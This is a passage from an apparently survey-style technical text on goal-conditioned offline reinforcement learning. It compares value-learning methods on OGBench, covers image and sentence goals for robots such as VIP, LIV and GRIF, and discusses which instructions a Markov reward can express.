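Much of the later work concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Relabelling suits this setting because any later state in a trajectory can serve as the goal for an earlier one, so the recordings need no rewards or stated goals. The difficulty is the maximum over actions in the Bellman optimality equation. If the network overestimates the value of an action that never occurs in the recordings, the maximum selects it, and no new experience corrects the mistake.

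The methods differ mainly in their training targets. Many give the reward for being at the goal instead of for the step that enters it, so a goal $d$ steps away is worth $\gamma^d$ rather than $\gamma^{d-1}$, but the best actions stay the same.

The simplest target is the Monte Carlo return. If a trajectory passes through $s_i$ and later reaches $s_j$, $Q(s_i,a_i,s_j)$ moves towards $\gamma^{j-i}$. Training is stable, but as Park, Oberai and colleagues note in *Transitive RL* (2025), the target is biased if the environment or the recorded behaviour is random.

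Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates how likely the agent is to reach a goal. The connection with values comes from interpreting $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction stops at each step. If the agent receives a reward of $1-\gamma$ whenever it is at $g$, then, as Schroecker and Isbell show,

$$Q^\pi(s,a,g) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = g \mid s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a,\, \pi)$$

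This is the probability that the agent is at $g$ when the interaction stops. In continuous spaces it becomes a probability density.

A contrastive method learns such probabilities by classification. Given a state, an action and a candidate goal, the network predicts whether the candidate came later in the same trajectory or is a random state from the dataset. The ideal score is $\log\,[\,p(g|s,a)/p(g)\,]$, where $p(g)$ is how common $g$ is overall. Since $p(g)$ is the same for every action, the action with the highest score is the one most likely to lead to $g$. The method uses no Bellman backups, but its values are those of the policy that produced the dataset. Choosing the action with the highest value gives one step of improvement over that policy, and the result may still be far from optimal.

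Another approach learns the temporal distance $d(s,g)$ directly. The shortest route from $s$ to $g$ cannot be longer than a route through some intermediate state $w$, so temporal distances obey the triangle inequality:

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$$

Distances between states may be asymmetric, as in an environment with a one-way door. A distance that obeys the triangle inequality but need not be symmetric is called a quasimetric. In quasimetric reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, the network can represent only quasimetrics. Training pushes random pairs of states as far apart as possible while keeping the distance across each recorded step to at most 1. In the corridor, the triangle inequality then limits the distance from cell 1 to cell 5 to 4, and training pushes the estimate up to that limit, which is the true number of steps. This method needs no Bellman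 backups either, but it assumes the agent can repeat every recorded step at will, which is wrong if the step was a lucky outcome.

Goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning keeps the backup but replaces the maximum over actions with a learned value, $V(s,g)$. It moves $Q(s,a,g)$ towards the reward plus $\gamma V(s',g)$, and fits $V(s,g)$ to the $Q$-values of recorded actions only. The fit minimizes a squared error that weights underestimates by $\kappa$ and overestimates by $1-\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0.5$, $V$ is the average $Q$-value of the recorded actions, and as $\kappa$ approaches 1 it approaches their maximum. In cell 3 of the corridor, with cell 5 as the goal, stepping right had a value of 0.9 and stepping left 0.729. If the recordings contain both equally often, $V$ is 0.815 at $\kappa = 0.5$ and 0.883 at $\kappa = 0.9$.

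### Scores on OGBench

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on simulated tasks with 85 datasets. Each task has five start-goal pairs, and the score is the average success rate. In some tasks, a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid with 21 joints must cross a maze. In others, a robot arm stacks cubes or solves a puzzle in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours.

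The comparison included goal-conditioned imitation, which copies the recorded actions that preceded a goal, and a hierarchical version of implicit Q-learning. The hierarchical version learns one value function by backups and uses it to train two policies, one that chooses a nearby subgoal and one that moves towards it. The table gives success rates in percent for selected tasks.

| Task | Imitation | Implicit Q-learning | Hierarchical version | Contrastive | Quasimetric |
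|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bellman backups* | *no* | *yes* | *yes* | *no* | *no* |
| Ant, large maze | 24 | 34 | 91 | 83 | 75 |
| Ant, large maze, short recordings | 3 | 7 | 67 | 11 | 18 |
| Ant, maze with random teleporters | 26 | 35 | 42 | 53 | 35 |
| Ant, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 65 | 16 | 14 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Point, giant maze | 1 | 0 | 46 | 27 | 68 |
| Arm, one cube | 6 | 68 | 15 | 19 | 5 |
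| Arm, puzzle with 3 × 3 buttons | 2 | 95 | 12 | 3 | 1 |

Bellman backups alone do not explain the ranking. Plain implicit Q-learning is the best method for the arm and one of the worst in the mazes, while the contrastive method shows the opposite pattern. The hierarchical version leads in most of the mazes, but it differs from the others in both its policy and its value function, so its lead does not isolate the effect of backups.

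Backups should help most when no single recording connects the start to the goal. The short recordings each cover at most four cells of the maze, and the agent has to join up to eight recordings to reach a goal. A Monte Carlo or contrastive target only covers goals reached later in the same trajectory, while a backup can pass a value from one trajectory to another through a state they share. On these recordings, the contrastive score fell from 83% to 11%, while the hierarchical score fell only from 91% to 67%. But plain implicit Q-learning, which also uses backups, fell to 7%, so backups alone are not enough.

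The contrastive method did best in the maze where teleporters send the agent to a random exit and one exit is a dead end. The hierarchical version fits state values directly to the recorded next states, so it cannot tell whether a good outcome came from the action or from chance, and it overestimates the value of using the teleporters.

Performance also depended on what the recordings contained. Implicit Q-learning moved a single cube successfully 99% of the time when the recorded actions included some random noise, but 6% of the time when the recordings contained only clean expert movements, because those recordings covered too few situations.

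### Why long horizons are difficult

Plain implicit Q-learning scored 0% in all three giant mazes, where a route can take thousands of steps. Each Bellman backup copies the error in the next state's estimate into the current one and can add an error of its own. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (Jawaid, 2026) uses a simple model to show that if each backup adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, a value that depends on a chain of $D$ backups can be wrong by as much as $D\epsilon$.

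Discounting shrinks the errors passed along the chain, but it also shrinks the differences in value that the policy relies on. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal 500 steps away has a value of about 0.0066, and moving one step closer adds only 0.00007. An error of 0.0002 can therefore make a step backwards look better than a step forwards. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (Venugopal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this sensitivity on five expert routes through the giant ant maze by adding a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05% at every backup. The values no longer rose steadily towards the goal, and they were noisiest near the start of the route.

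For a direct measurement, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, built a combination lock, a chain of states with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the beginning. They compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds up $n = 64$ recorded rewards before it uses an estimate:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a} Q(s_{t+n},a)$$

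With 4,096 states, it takes 4,096 successive one-step backups to carry information about the goal to the start, but only 64 of the longer backups. The correct values are the same for both versions, and the datasets covered everything each version needed. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, performance fell faster with one-step backups. Both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the truth, so a low training error does not guarantee correct values. The one-step version's errors also grew with distance from the end of the chain. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

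More data wasn't enough either. The same team generated up to a billion transitions each for four of the hardest OGBench tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. Implicit Q-learning, contrastive learning and two other standard methods often levelled off far below full success, and all four failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped one of the methods on some tasks but did not solve them.

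### Fewer backups for the same distance

In the billion-transition experiments, replacing one-step targets with $n$-step targets substantially raised success rates on many tasks, with the same network and training objective. The eight-cube task also required a two-level policy. Even with perfect values, a single policy has to learn the right first action for every distant goal, while a two-level policy can choose a nearby subgoal first. The team's method, SHARSA, combines both changes. A high-level policy proposes several subgoals, a value function trained on $n$-step targets selects one, and a low-level policy imitates the recorded actions that led to it. SHARSA was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all.

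An $n$-step target includes whatever the recorded agent did during those $n$ steps, so using one assumes that short stretches of the recordings are close to optimal. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and shows that learning from fixed-length segments can make a good policy indistinguishable from a bad one, even with unlimited data in a simple deterministic MDP. A method that evaluates a segment only by what happens inside it cannot detect later consequences.

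Action chunks remove part of the first problem. An action chunk is a short sequence of robot actions that the policy proposes and the value function scores as one unit. Because $Q$ takes the whole sequence as input, a target that skips $k$ steps evaluates exactly those $k$ actions, not a mixture of the agent's choices and the recorded ones.

Jawaid combined chunks with a hierarchy in a method called HiQC. The high level makes backups across $c$ steps and the low level makes backups across chunks of $k$ steps. For a task of $T$ steps, the error model gives a bound of

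$$\frac{T}{c}\,\epsilon_H + \frac{c}{k}\,\epsilon_L$$

where $\epsilon_H$ and $\epsilon_L$ are the largest errors per backup at the two levels. With the settings for the humanoid, $c = 100$ and $k = 5$, a route of 3,000 steps involves chains of 30 and 20 backups. Without chunks the second chain would have 100, and without either device there would be a single chain of 3,000. Jawaid offers the model as intuition rather than a guarantee, since it leaves out how neural networks behave in training.

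On nine OGBench tasks, HiQC had an average success rate of 53%, compared with 42% for hierarchical implicit Q-learning and 23% for contrastive learning. In the giant maze, the humanoid's success rate rose from 10% to 33%, and the point's from 44% to 80%. The ant, with chunks of only two actions, stayed at 68%. The gains did not extend to all the arm tasks. On a puzzle with 24 buttons, HiQC reached only 1%, while decoupled Q-chunking, which backs up values over 25 steps but executes only 5 actions at a time, reached 16%. Very long chunks made HiQC worse, probably because the robot carries out each chunk without reacting to what happens.

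Venugopal and colleagues made the reward denser without changing the length of the chain. Their method learns which states tend to follow each action in the recordings, and gives a higher reward when those states lie close to the goal. Under certain assumptions about the data and the environment, the optimal policy stays the same. Across 13 tasks, performance was 2.2 times that of the same algorithm with sparse rewards. The denser rewards that failed in 2017 used the straight-line distance between object and target, which does not account for how the object can be moved.

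### Combining two shorter routes

Skipping steps shortens the chain by a constant factor. The triangle inequality allows a larger reduction. In a deterministic environment the optimal value is $\gamma^{d(s,g)}$, so adding two distances corresponds to multiplying two values, and this gives the update

$$V(s,g) \leftarrow \max_{w}\, V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

If $w$ is halfway between $s$ and $g$, each round of updates doubles the distance that the values cover, so 10 rounds are enough for 1,000 steps. Kaelbling used the inequality in 1993, but with neural networks, the maximum over all states tends to pick a $w$ whose value is overestimated. In *Transitive RL*, Park and colleagues restrict $w$ to states between $s$ and $g$ on a recorded trajectory, and replace the maximum with the asymmetric loss from implicit Q-learning.

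They tested the method on datasets of a billion transitions. The one-step, Monte Carlo and transitive versions shared nearly all their other settings, so this comparison is a better test of the targets than the OGBench table. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | One-step backups | Monte Carlo | Contrastive | Quasimetric | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3 | 79 | 62 | 3 | 79 |
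| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 19 | 47 | 1 | 0 | 97 |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 13 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 51 |

Over these distances, plain Monte Carlo targets beat one-step Bellman backups on every task. The $n$-step targets matched the transitive method, but only with the best $n$ for each task.

*GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analyses two weaknesses of the transitive update. The first is that it assumes the agent can repeat any recorded step at will. Suppose the only action in $s$ leads to $A$ or $B$ with equal probability, and the goal is 1 step from $A$ and 10 steps from $B$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the correct value of $s$ is $\frac{1}{2}\gamma^2 + \frac{1}{2}\gamma^{11} = 0.938$. The transitive update gives $\gamma^2 = 0.980$, as if the agent could always choose $A$, and more data does not correct this. The second weakness is that if a state and a goal never occur on the same trajectory,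 no recorded state lies between them, so the update never trains the value for that pair.

A one-step Bellman backup repairs both. Averaged over many recordings, its target includes $A$ and $B$ in the right proportions, and it needs only a transition and a goal, which can come from anywhere in the dataset. GTRL uses the one-step target for goals from elsewhere. For goals on the same trajectory it takes the larger of the one-step and transitive targets, and it reduces hindsight bias by giving each example the weight

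$$\frac{Q(s,a,g)}{\gamma V(s',g)}$$

This ratio compares the average outcome of the action with the outcome that occurred, so a lucky step towards the goal counts for less.

Chowdhury and colleagues evaluated 19 OGBench tasks. GTRL averaged 42% success in the teleporter mazes, against 33% for the transitive method. The averages were 35% and 10% on tasks with short recordings, and 73% and 55% on ten standard deterministic tasks. GTRL had the highest average of any method in all three groups, but it did not lead on every task. With short recordings of the point agent in a large maze, quasimetric learning reached 84% and no other method exceeded 34%. Training without goals from other trajectories lowered success by up to 61 percentage points. These tests gave the agent a simplified description of the goal, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in the OGBench table.

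All these methods train a single network for all goals and then leave it fixed. GC-TTT, the method in *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience*, continues training while the agent pursues a goal. It searches the dataset for transitions that are relevant to the agent's current state and useful for its current goal, trains the policy on them for a few steps, and repeats this as the agent moves. On a range of maze and arm tasks, this improved the policy more than enlarging the network did with a similar amount of computation.

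The methods differ in whether they can use a sentence as a goal. The transitive update requires goals to be states, because $w$ in the product $V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$ is both a goal and a starting state. Quasimetric distances have the same requirement. An instruction such as "put the red cup on the shelf" can be a goal, but an agent cannot start from it. Contrastive learning requires only matched pairs of experience and goal, and implicit Q-learning requires only a reward for each transition, so both can use a sentence as the goal if those pairs or rewards are available.

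## Image goals and sentences matched to them

A photograph can serve as the goal for a robot with a camera. To ask the robot to put the red cup on the shelf, a person puts the cup there, takes a picture with the robot's camera and moves the cup back. The policy and the value function then receive two images, the current view and the goal.

Goal relabelling still works, because any later frame can serve as the goal for an earlier one without anyone having to describe it. In *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, Myers, He and colleagues (2023) used about 54,000 recordings of a robot arm, only 7,000 of which came with written instructions. For the other 47,000, they used the final frame as the goal half the time and a random intermediate frame otherwise.

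Checking whether an image goal has been reached is harder. Two photographs of the same scene almost never match exactly, because sensor noise and small changes in the light alter some pixel values. A reward for an exact match would therefore stay at 0 even when the cup is in the right place. Basing the reward on the pixel difference is little better, because a moving shadow changes more pixels than a small cup in the wrong place.

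A photograph also fixes details that the user doesn't care about, such as the daylight, the plates next to the cup and the position of the robot's arm. Colas and colleagues treat a goal as a set of constraints on states. An image goal constrains the agent to a single point, while "find a red object or a wooden one" leaves many states open. People who want a robot to go somewhere also rarely have a photograph of the place, as Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation*.

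### Distances between compressed images

The early remedy was to compare compressed images instead of pixels. In a variational autoencoder, one network compresses an image into a short vector, called its latent code, and another reconstructs the image from that code. In a 2018 method by Nair and colleagues, the agent's reward depends on the distance between the codes of the current image and the goal image.

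Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2019), in *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, used latent codes to plan as well. Their value function $V(s,g,t)$ estimates how close the policy will get to $g$ within $t$ steps. It is 0 if the policy arrives and negative if it falls short. A planner looks for subgoals $g_1,\dots,g_K$ that make the worst shortfall along the route as small as possible:

$$\max\big(|V(s,g_1,t_1)|,\ |V(g_1,g_2,t_2)|,\ \dots,\ |V(g_K,g,t_{K+1})|\big)$$

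Three subgoals given as small colour images contain more than 10,000 numbers, and hardly any combination of those numbers looks like a real scene. When the planner searched over pixels directly, it found meaningless images that the value function happened to score highly. Searching over latent codes, with a penalty for improbable ones, kept the subgoals realistic.

In one test, a simulated arm had to push a puck to one place and then move its hand to another. A policy using three subgoals, 25 steps apart, got the puck within 10 cm of its target after 400,000 training steps, and the next best method needed five times as much experience. Policies without subgoals often moved the hand to its place in the goal image and ignored the puck, which the image does not mark as more important than the hand.

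Latent codes have a similar weakness, because an autoencoder keeps whatever helps reconstruct the picture, whether or not it matters for the task. The 2018 method performed better when Nasiriany and colleagues replaced its learned reward with a distance defined for the task.

### A value function learned from video

A more useful distance between two images would be the time it takes to get from one to the other. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, learned such a distance from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. Their method, VIP, takes a clip of any length from a video and treats its last frame as the goal. The reward is 0 at the goal frame and −1 at every other frame. Requiring an exact match with the goal image causes no trouble here because the goal's position in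 the clip is known.

The videos don't record actions in a form that a robot could use, so Q-learning is impossible. VIP starts from a different problem, which is to find the best policy for the person in the video that stays close to what the person did. Convex duality turns this search over policies into a search over value functions, and if transitions are deterministic, the actions drop out. The value is the negative distance between two embeddings, $V(o,g) = -\lVert \phi(o) - \phi(g) \rVert$, and training minimizes

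$$\mathbb{E}_g\Big[-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{o_0}\big[V(o_0,g)\big] + \log \mathbb{E}_{(o,o')}\big[\exp\big(V(o,g) - r_g(o) - \gamma V(o',g)\big)\big]\Big]$$

Here $o_0$ is the first frame of a clip, $o$ and $o'$ are neighbouring frames, and $r_g(o)$ is the reward. The exponent is the value of a frame minus its one-step Bellman target, $r_g(o) + \gamma V(o',g)$, which is the temporal-difference error with its sign reversed.

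Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and $o$ is two steps from the goal. The correct values are −1 for $o'$ and $-1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -1.9$ for $o$, so the exponent is 0 and the exponential is 1. If the network gives $o$ a value of −1.5, the exponent is 0.4 and the exponential rises to 1.49. The second term therefore penalizes a frame that is too close to the goal compared with the frame after it. The first term pulls the opening frame towards the goal. Together, the two terms spread a clip's frames out in order of time.

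A robot can then use the change in value from one frame to the next, $V(o_{t+1},g) - V(o_t,g)$, as a dense reward for approaching a goal image. In a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks and three camera views, a planner that scored action sequences with this reward solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when it could search more. With the other image representations, more search often made the results worse, because the planner found images that scored well but were no nearer to the goal. Reinforcement learning with VIP's reward reached 40% success, compared with 0% when the policy received VIP's embeddings as input but learned from the true sparse reward.

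Ma and colleagues also trained policies for a real robot arm on about 20 demonstrations per task. One policy imitated all recorded actions equally, and another gave more weight to actions with high VIP rewards. The table gives success rates in percent over ten trials. R3M is an earlier representation trained on the same videos.

| Task | Equal weights, VIP embeddings | Weighted by VIP's reward | Weighted by R3M's reward |
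|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| Push a bottle | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| Place a melon | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 20 | 90 | 0 |

The gains are large for ten trials, and largest on the two tasks with several stages. They show that a value function trained only on videos of people can measure a robot's progress. However, each policy learned one task, and each goal was still a photograph.

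### From image goals to sentences

One way to follow an instruction is to turn it into an image first. In *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020), a high-level policy generates a visual goal from the instruction and the current view, and a separately trained policy reaches it. Most later methods skip this step and train a text encoder to map the sentence into the same space as the goal images.

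LIV, the method that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) describe in *LIV*, extends VIP in this way. In the training objective, the embedding of the goal image $\phi(g)$ can simply be replaced by the embedding $\psi(\ell)$ of a sentence $\ell$ that describes the clip. The objective then has a close connection with CLIP, a widely used vision-language model (VLM), which is a model pretrained on images and text. CLIP learns to give matching images and captions similar embeddings and to separate the rest. Consider a clip that shows only its final frame $g$, over and over. Since $o$ and $o'$ are now both $g$, the exponent becomes

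$$V(g,\ell) + 1 - \gamma V(g,\ell) = (1-\gamma)V(g,\ell) + 1$$

and the whole objective reduces to

$$1 + \mathbb{E}_{(g,\ell)}\left[-\log \frac{e^{(1-\gamma)V(g,\ell)}}{\mathbb{E}_{g'}\big[e^{(1-\gamma)V(g',\ell)}\big]}\right]$$

Apart from the constant, this is the loss CLIP uses to match captions to pictures. Such matching is therefore the special case of value learning in which the state never changes.

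The final version of LIV applies the full objective only to image goals and adds the matching loss for sentences, which have no Bellman term of their own. A sentence gets its values from being close, in the embedding space, to the final frame of the clip it describes, so those values can be right only if the sentence and frame are matched correctly.

LIV started from CLIP's weights and trained on 90,000 annotated clips of people in their kitchens. Ma and colleagues then used its language reward to plan in two simulated environments, before and after training LIV further on data from each environment. The figures are success rates in percent.

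| Reward model | Kitchen, 5 tasks | MetaWorld, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0 | 18 |
| CLIP, trained further with its own loss | 3 | 31 |
| CLIP, trained further with LIV's loss | 15 | 45 |
| LIV | 1 | 30 |
| LIV, trained further with LIV's loss | 20 | 55 |

The second and third rows differ only in training objective, and the objective with the temporal term did better. Training with CLIP's own loss matched the last frame of each recording to its sentence almost perfectly, but the scores of earlier frames varied erratically, so they give a planner little guidance. The fourth row shows that without data from the simulated kitchen, LIV's language reward was nearly useless there.

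### Matching sentences to changes

Unlike a picture caption, an instruction usually describes a change. A photograph of a pan in the middle of the table could show the right outcome for "move the pan to the left" or "move the pan to the right", depending on where the pan started. GRIF, the method in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, therefore matches each sentence to the first and last frames of a recording. Myers and colleagues modified CLIP's image network to take both images at once and trained it on the 7,000 labelled recordings. They then trained one policy on all the recordings to imitate the recorded actions, given a vector from either a sentence or a pair of images.

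A real robot attempted 15 new instructions, with five or ten trials each. Success rates per instruction ranged from 60% to 100% and averaged 81%. The best of the other methods averaged 45%, and a policy trained only on the labelled recordings completed none of the tasks. This is good evidence that unlabelled recordings help a robot follow sentences, provided that sentences and image goals share one space.

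In the scene with eight instructions, GRIF averaged 74%. Without the first frame it averaged 41%, a substantial drop but not the almost complete failure the paper describes. Without CLIP's pretrained weights it averaged 8%. Much of GRIF's ability to match new sentences to the right objects therefore came from the captions CLIP was trained on, not from the robot's experience.

GRIF's matching loss does not account for the order of events within a recording. *Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a second matching loss between the current frame and a frame a random number of steps later. As in contrastive reinforcement learning, this gives high scores to outcomes that tend to follow the current state. The policy still imitates recorded actions and never uses the scores to choose among them. The extra loss only shapes the vectors the policy receives.

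The aim was to follow instructions that combine familiar steps in new ways, such as moving a pepper off a towel and then sweeping the towel aside. The tests covered 13 tasks in four scenes, and the robot received either a sentence or a goal image for each task. The average success rates in percent were as follows.

| Training | Sentence | Goal image |
|---|---|---|
| GRIF, no temporal loss | 20 | 18 |
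| With temporal loss | 78 | 72 |

On the three hardest tasks, where one step must come before another, the success rate was 60% with sentences and 43% with images. The best competing methods reached 33% and 20%.

In this comparison, the policy learned to combine steps without a Bellman backup. Weighting the imitation by estimated progress, a substitute for a learned value function, made no significant difference. However, the robot data consist of demonstrations, in which most actions are worth copying. On the simulated OGBench tasks, the same method did well in several mazes when trained on short recordings, but when trained on noisy recordings to move a single cube, it succeeded only 9% of the time. Implicit Q-learning, which uses backups, nearly always completed that cube task.

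Myers and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the policy's error can grow on longer tasks. For a task twice as long as those in training, the bound on the mean squared error per action dimension rises by 0.25. They assume that actions lie between 0 and 1, so a policy that always outputs 0.5 also stays within that margin. The support for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

### Describing a goal by its distances

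Matching to sentences is one way to remove the irrelevant details from a goal image. Another is to describe the goal only by how long it takes to get there. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, represent a goal by its temporal distances from all states:

$$g \mapsto \big(d(s_1,g),\, d(s_2,g),\, \dots\big)$$

In the five-cell corridor, cell 5 becomes (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) and cell 1 becomes (0, 1, 2, 3, 4). Two photographs of the same arrangement in different light have identical lists, because the light doesn't affect how many steps the robot needs. The paper proves this for environments where each image determines the underlying state, and also proves that the list contains enough information for an optimal policy.

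A complete list is impractical for images, so the method learns an approximation. It trains a two-stream value function $\phi(s) \cdot \psi(g)$ with goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning, then keeps only the goal embedding $\psi(g)$ and uses it as the goal input for a second learner. Bellman backups therefore shape the goal embedding even if the second learner doesn't use them.

The new representation raised one standard learner's average success rate from 34% to 41% across 13 OGBench tasks in which the agent sees positions and joint angles. It was best or joint best on five of the seven tasks with camera images, and in the medium ant maze it raised success from 66% to 78%. On the two button puzzles it scored 0%, against 22% and 65% for a network that received the raw goal image. That network stacks the current image and the goal image before processing them, so it can compare them button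 by button. When it had to process them separately, it also scored 0%. This is a concern for language goals, because a sentence cannot be stacked with an image in that way.

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested how much the quality of the distances matters. In mazes, where exact distances can be computed, they fed those distances to the same learners. In the large ant maze, success was 32% with the learned representation, 30% with exact distances and 32% with random numbers that only identified the goal cell. Attaching the same random numbers to the agent's current position instead raised success to about 72%.

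In that maze, then, the agent mainly had trouble telling its own position apart from nearby ones. The distances still had some value, since the learned goal representation raised success from 71% to 84% once Sakib and colleagues had supplied better position features. They found no such benefit from position features in tasks with a robot arm, and they didn't test images. Random codes also can't help with a goal absent from training, because the code for a new cell is unrelated to the others. We can therefore conclude little from this result about new sentences, where similar goals need similar representations.

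### One picture and many acceptable outcomes

All of these methods match a sentence to individual images, but a sentence such as "put the red cup on the shelf" describes a set of outcomes. The cup can stand at either end of the shelf, and other objects, such as plates, can be anywhere. The people who judged GRIF's trials also accepted a range of outcomes, counting an object as on the towel if any part of it was.

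When outcomes are certain, the distance to a set of goals is the distance to its nearest member. For the instruction "go to either end" in the corridor, the correct distances from cells 1 to 5 are (0, 1, 2, 1, 0), the smaller of each cell's distances to the two ends. If the sentence is paired with both outcomes in training, a matching loss tends to place its vector somewhere between theirs. If distances are dot products and the sentence's vector lies exactly halfway, each distance is the average of the two, which gives (2, 2, 2, 2, 2). An agent in cell 2 that relies on these distances has no reason to step left.

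The difference is larger when outcomes are random. Suppose a robot slides a puck onto a tray, where it stops in the left or right half with equal probability. The shot matches a picture of the puck in the left half only half of the time, but it always satisfies the sentence "slide the puck onto the tray". Even the highest value among the pictures is therefore lower than the value of the sentence.

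In practice, matched sentences worked at least as well as goal images overall in the robot tests with the temporal loss. When the task was to collect different kinds of food, sentences reached 83% and images 60%. This gap may exist because a sentence leaves out irrelevant details that an image includes, but the experiment did not test that. In most of these tasks the acceptable outcomes also look alike, so a vector between them is still a useful target.

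Some instructions ask for things that the final scene doesn't show. Myers and colleagues give "pour the water slowly" as an example that GRIF handles poorly, because it concerns how the robot acts. The first and last frames are the same whether the robot pours slowly or fast. They also may not show the order of steps. One of the 13 tasks was to put corn on a plate and then sushi in a pot, and the final photograph looks the same if the sushi goes first. The environment enforces the order when a drawer must be open before the robot can take something out, but in the corn and sushi task only the word "then" specifies it.

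A photograph of a destination also leaves out the directions for reaching it. Dong and colleagues collected 117,048 navigation instructions, some of which mention landmarks to pass and corners at which to turn. They score a predicted route against the recorded one, so the score depends on the path taken as well as on reaching the destination.

Prohibitions are harder still. A robot disobeys "Put the red cup on the shelf without touching the plate" if it lifts the plate, places the cup and puts the plate back exactly where it was. Yet its first and last frames are identical to those of a robot that obeyed. Any value function that receives only those two frames as its goal must therefore assign the same values to the instruction with and without the prohibition.

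## Which instructions can be written as a reward

Unlike a pair of images, a reward can enforce "without touching the plate", because the agent receives a reward on every transition, and the episode can end with zero reward when the gripper touches the plate. But the rewards in the Bellman equation are Markov, meaning they depend only on the current transition, and some instructions can't be checked from one transition alone.

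### A task with no Markov reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the task from the reward. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind and chooses a reward function for a learning agent, Bob, who maximises it. Alice can specify her task in three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable
- as an ordering of policies, which may leave some of them tied or unranked
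- as an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which can include preferences about how the agent reaches a goal and how long it takes

A Markov reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same value from the start state and every other policy has a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable policy. A reward expresses an ordering of policies if their values from the start state follow the specified order, and an ordering of trajectories if their returns do.

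Abel and colleagues proved that each kind of task has at least one instance, in some environment, that no Markov reward can express. Their smallest example has two states with two actions each. We can picture the states as two rooms, each with a red and a green button. Pressing either button in the first room leads to the second. The instruction is "press a different colour in each room". Let $r_1$ and $g_1$ be the rewards for pressing red and green in the first room, and $r_2$ and $g_2$ those in the second.

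| First room | Second room | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | $r_1 + \gamma g_2$ | Yes |
| Green | Red | $g_1 + \gamma r_2$ | Yes |
| Red | Red | $r_1 + \gamma r_2$ | No |
| Green | Green | $g_1 + \gamma g_2$ | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to $r_1 + g_1 + \gamma(r_2 + g_2)$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable returns were higher than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be higher, so no choice of rewards works. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount factor or transition probabilities would not help in this example.

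Some environments contain no such task. In an environment with one state and two actions, Alice can accept the first action, the second or both, and she can express each choice by giving the accepted action a higher reward or giving both actions the same reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) therefore overstates the theorem when it informally restates it as holding for any finite environment.

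Tasks without a Markov reward are still common. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 sampled sets had no Markov reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. "Always move in the same direction" is a natural example of a task without one. On a grid, it has four acceptable policies, which disagree in every cell, and no Markov reward ranks exactly those four highest.

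Linear programming can find a suitable reward for a task, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. This works because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy makes each transition, so Alice's requirements become linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. The method requires the transition probabilities and a list of the acceptable policies, neither of which comes with a spoken instruction. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

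In the two-button example, a reward for pressing red in the first room and green in the second would make Bob carry out the instruction. Its only fault is that it treats the other acceptable solution as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. But they argue that the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly, because learning rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment.

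### Fetch the key, then open the door

Some instructions are harder to express because no policy that sees only the current state can carry them out. Suppose the instruction is "fetch the key, then open the door" in the five-cell corridor, with the key in cell 1, the door in cell 5, and the agent starting in cell 3. The agent picks up the key by entering cell 1, but the state contains only the agent's current cell number.

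In cell 3, the agent should step left until it has the key, and then step right. The reward also depends on the key. A step from cell 4 to cell 5 should earn 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't, although the transition is identical. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct values are as follows.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps left without the key | – | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
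| Value without the key | – | 0.656 | 0.590 | 0.531 | 0.478 |
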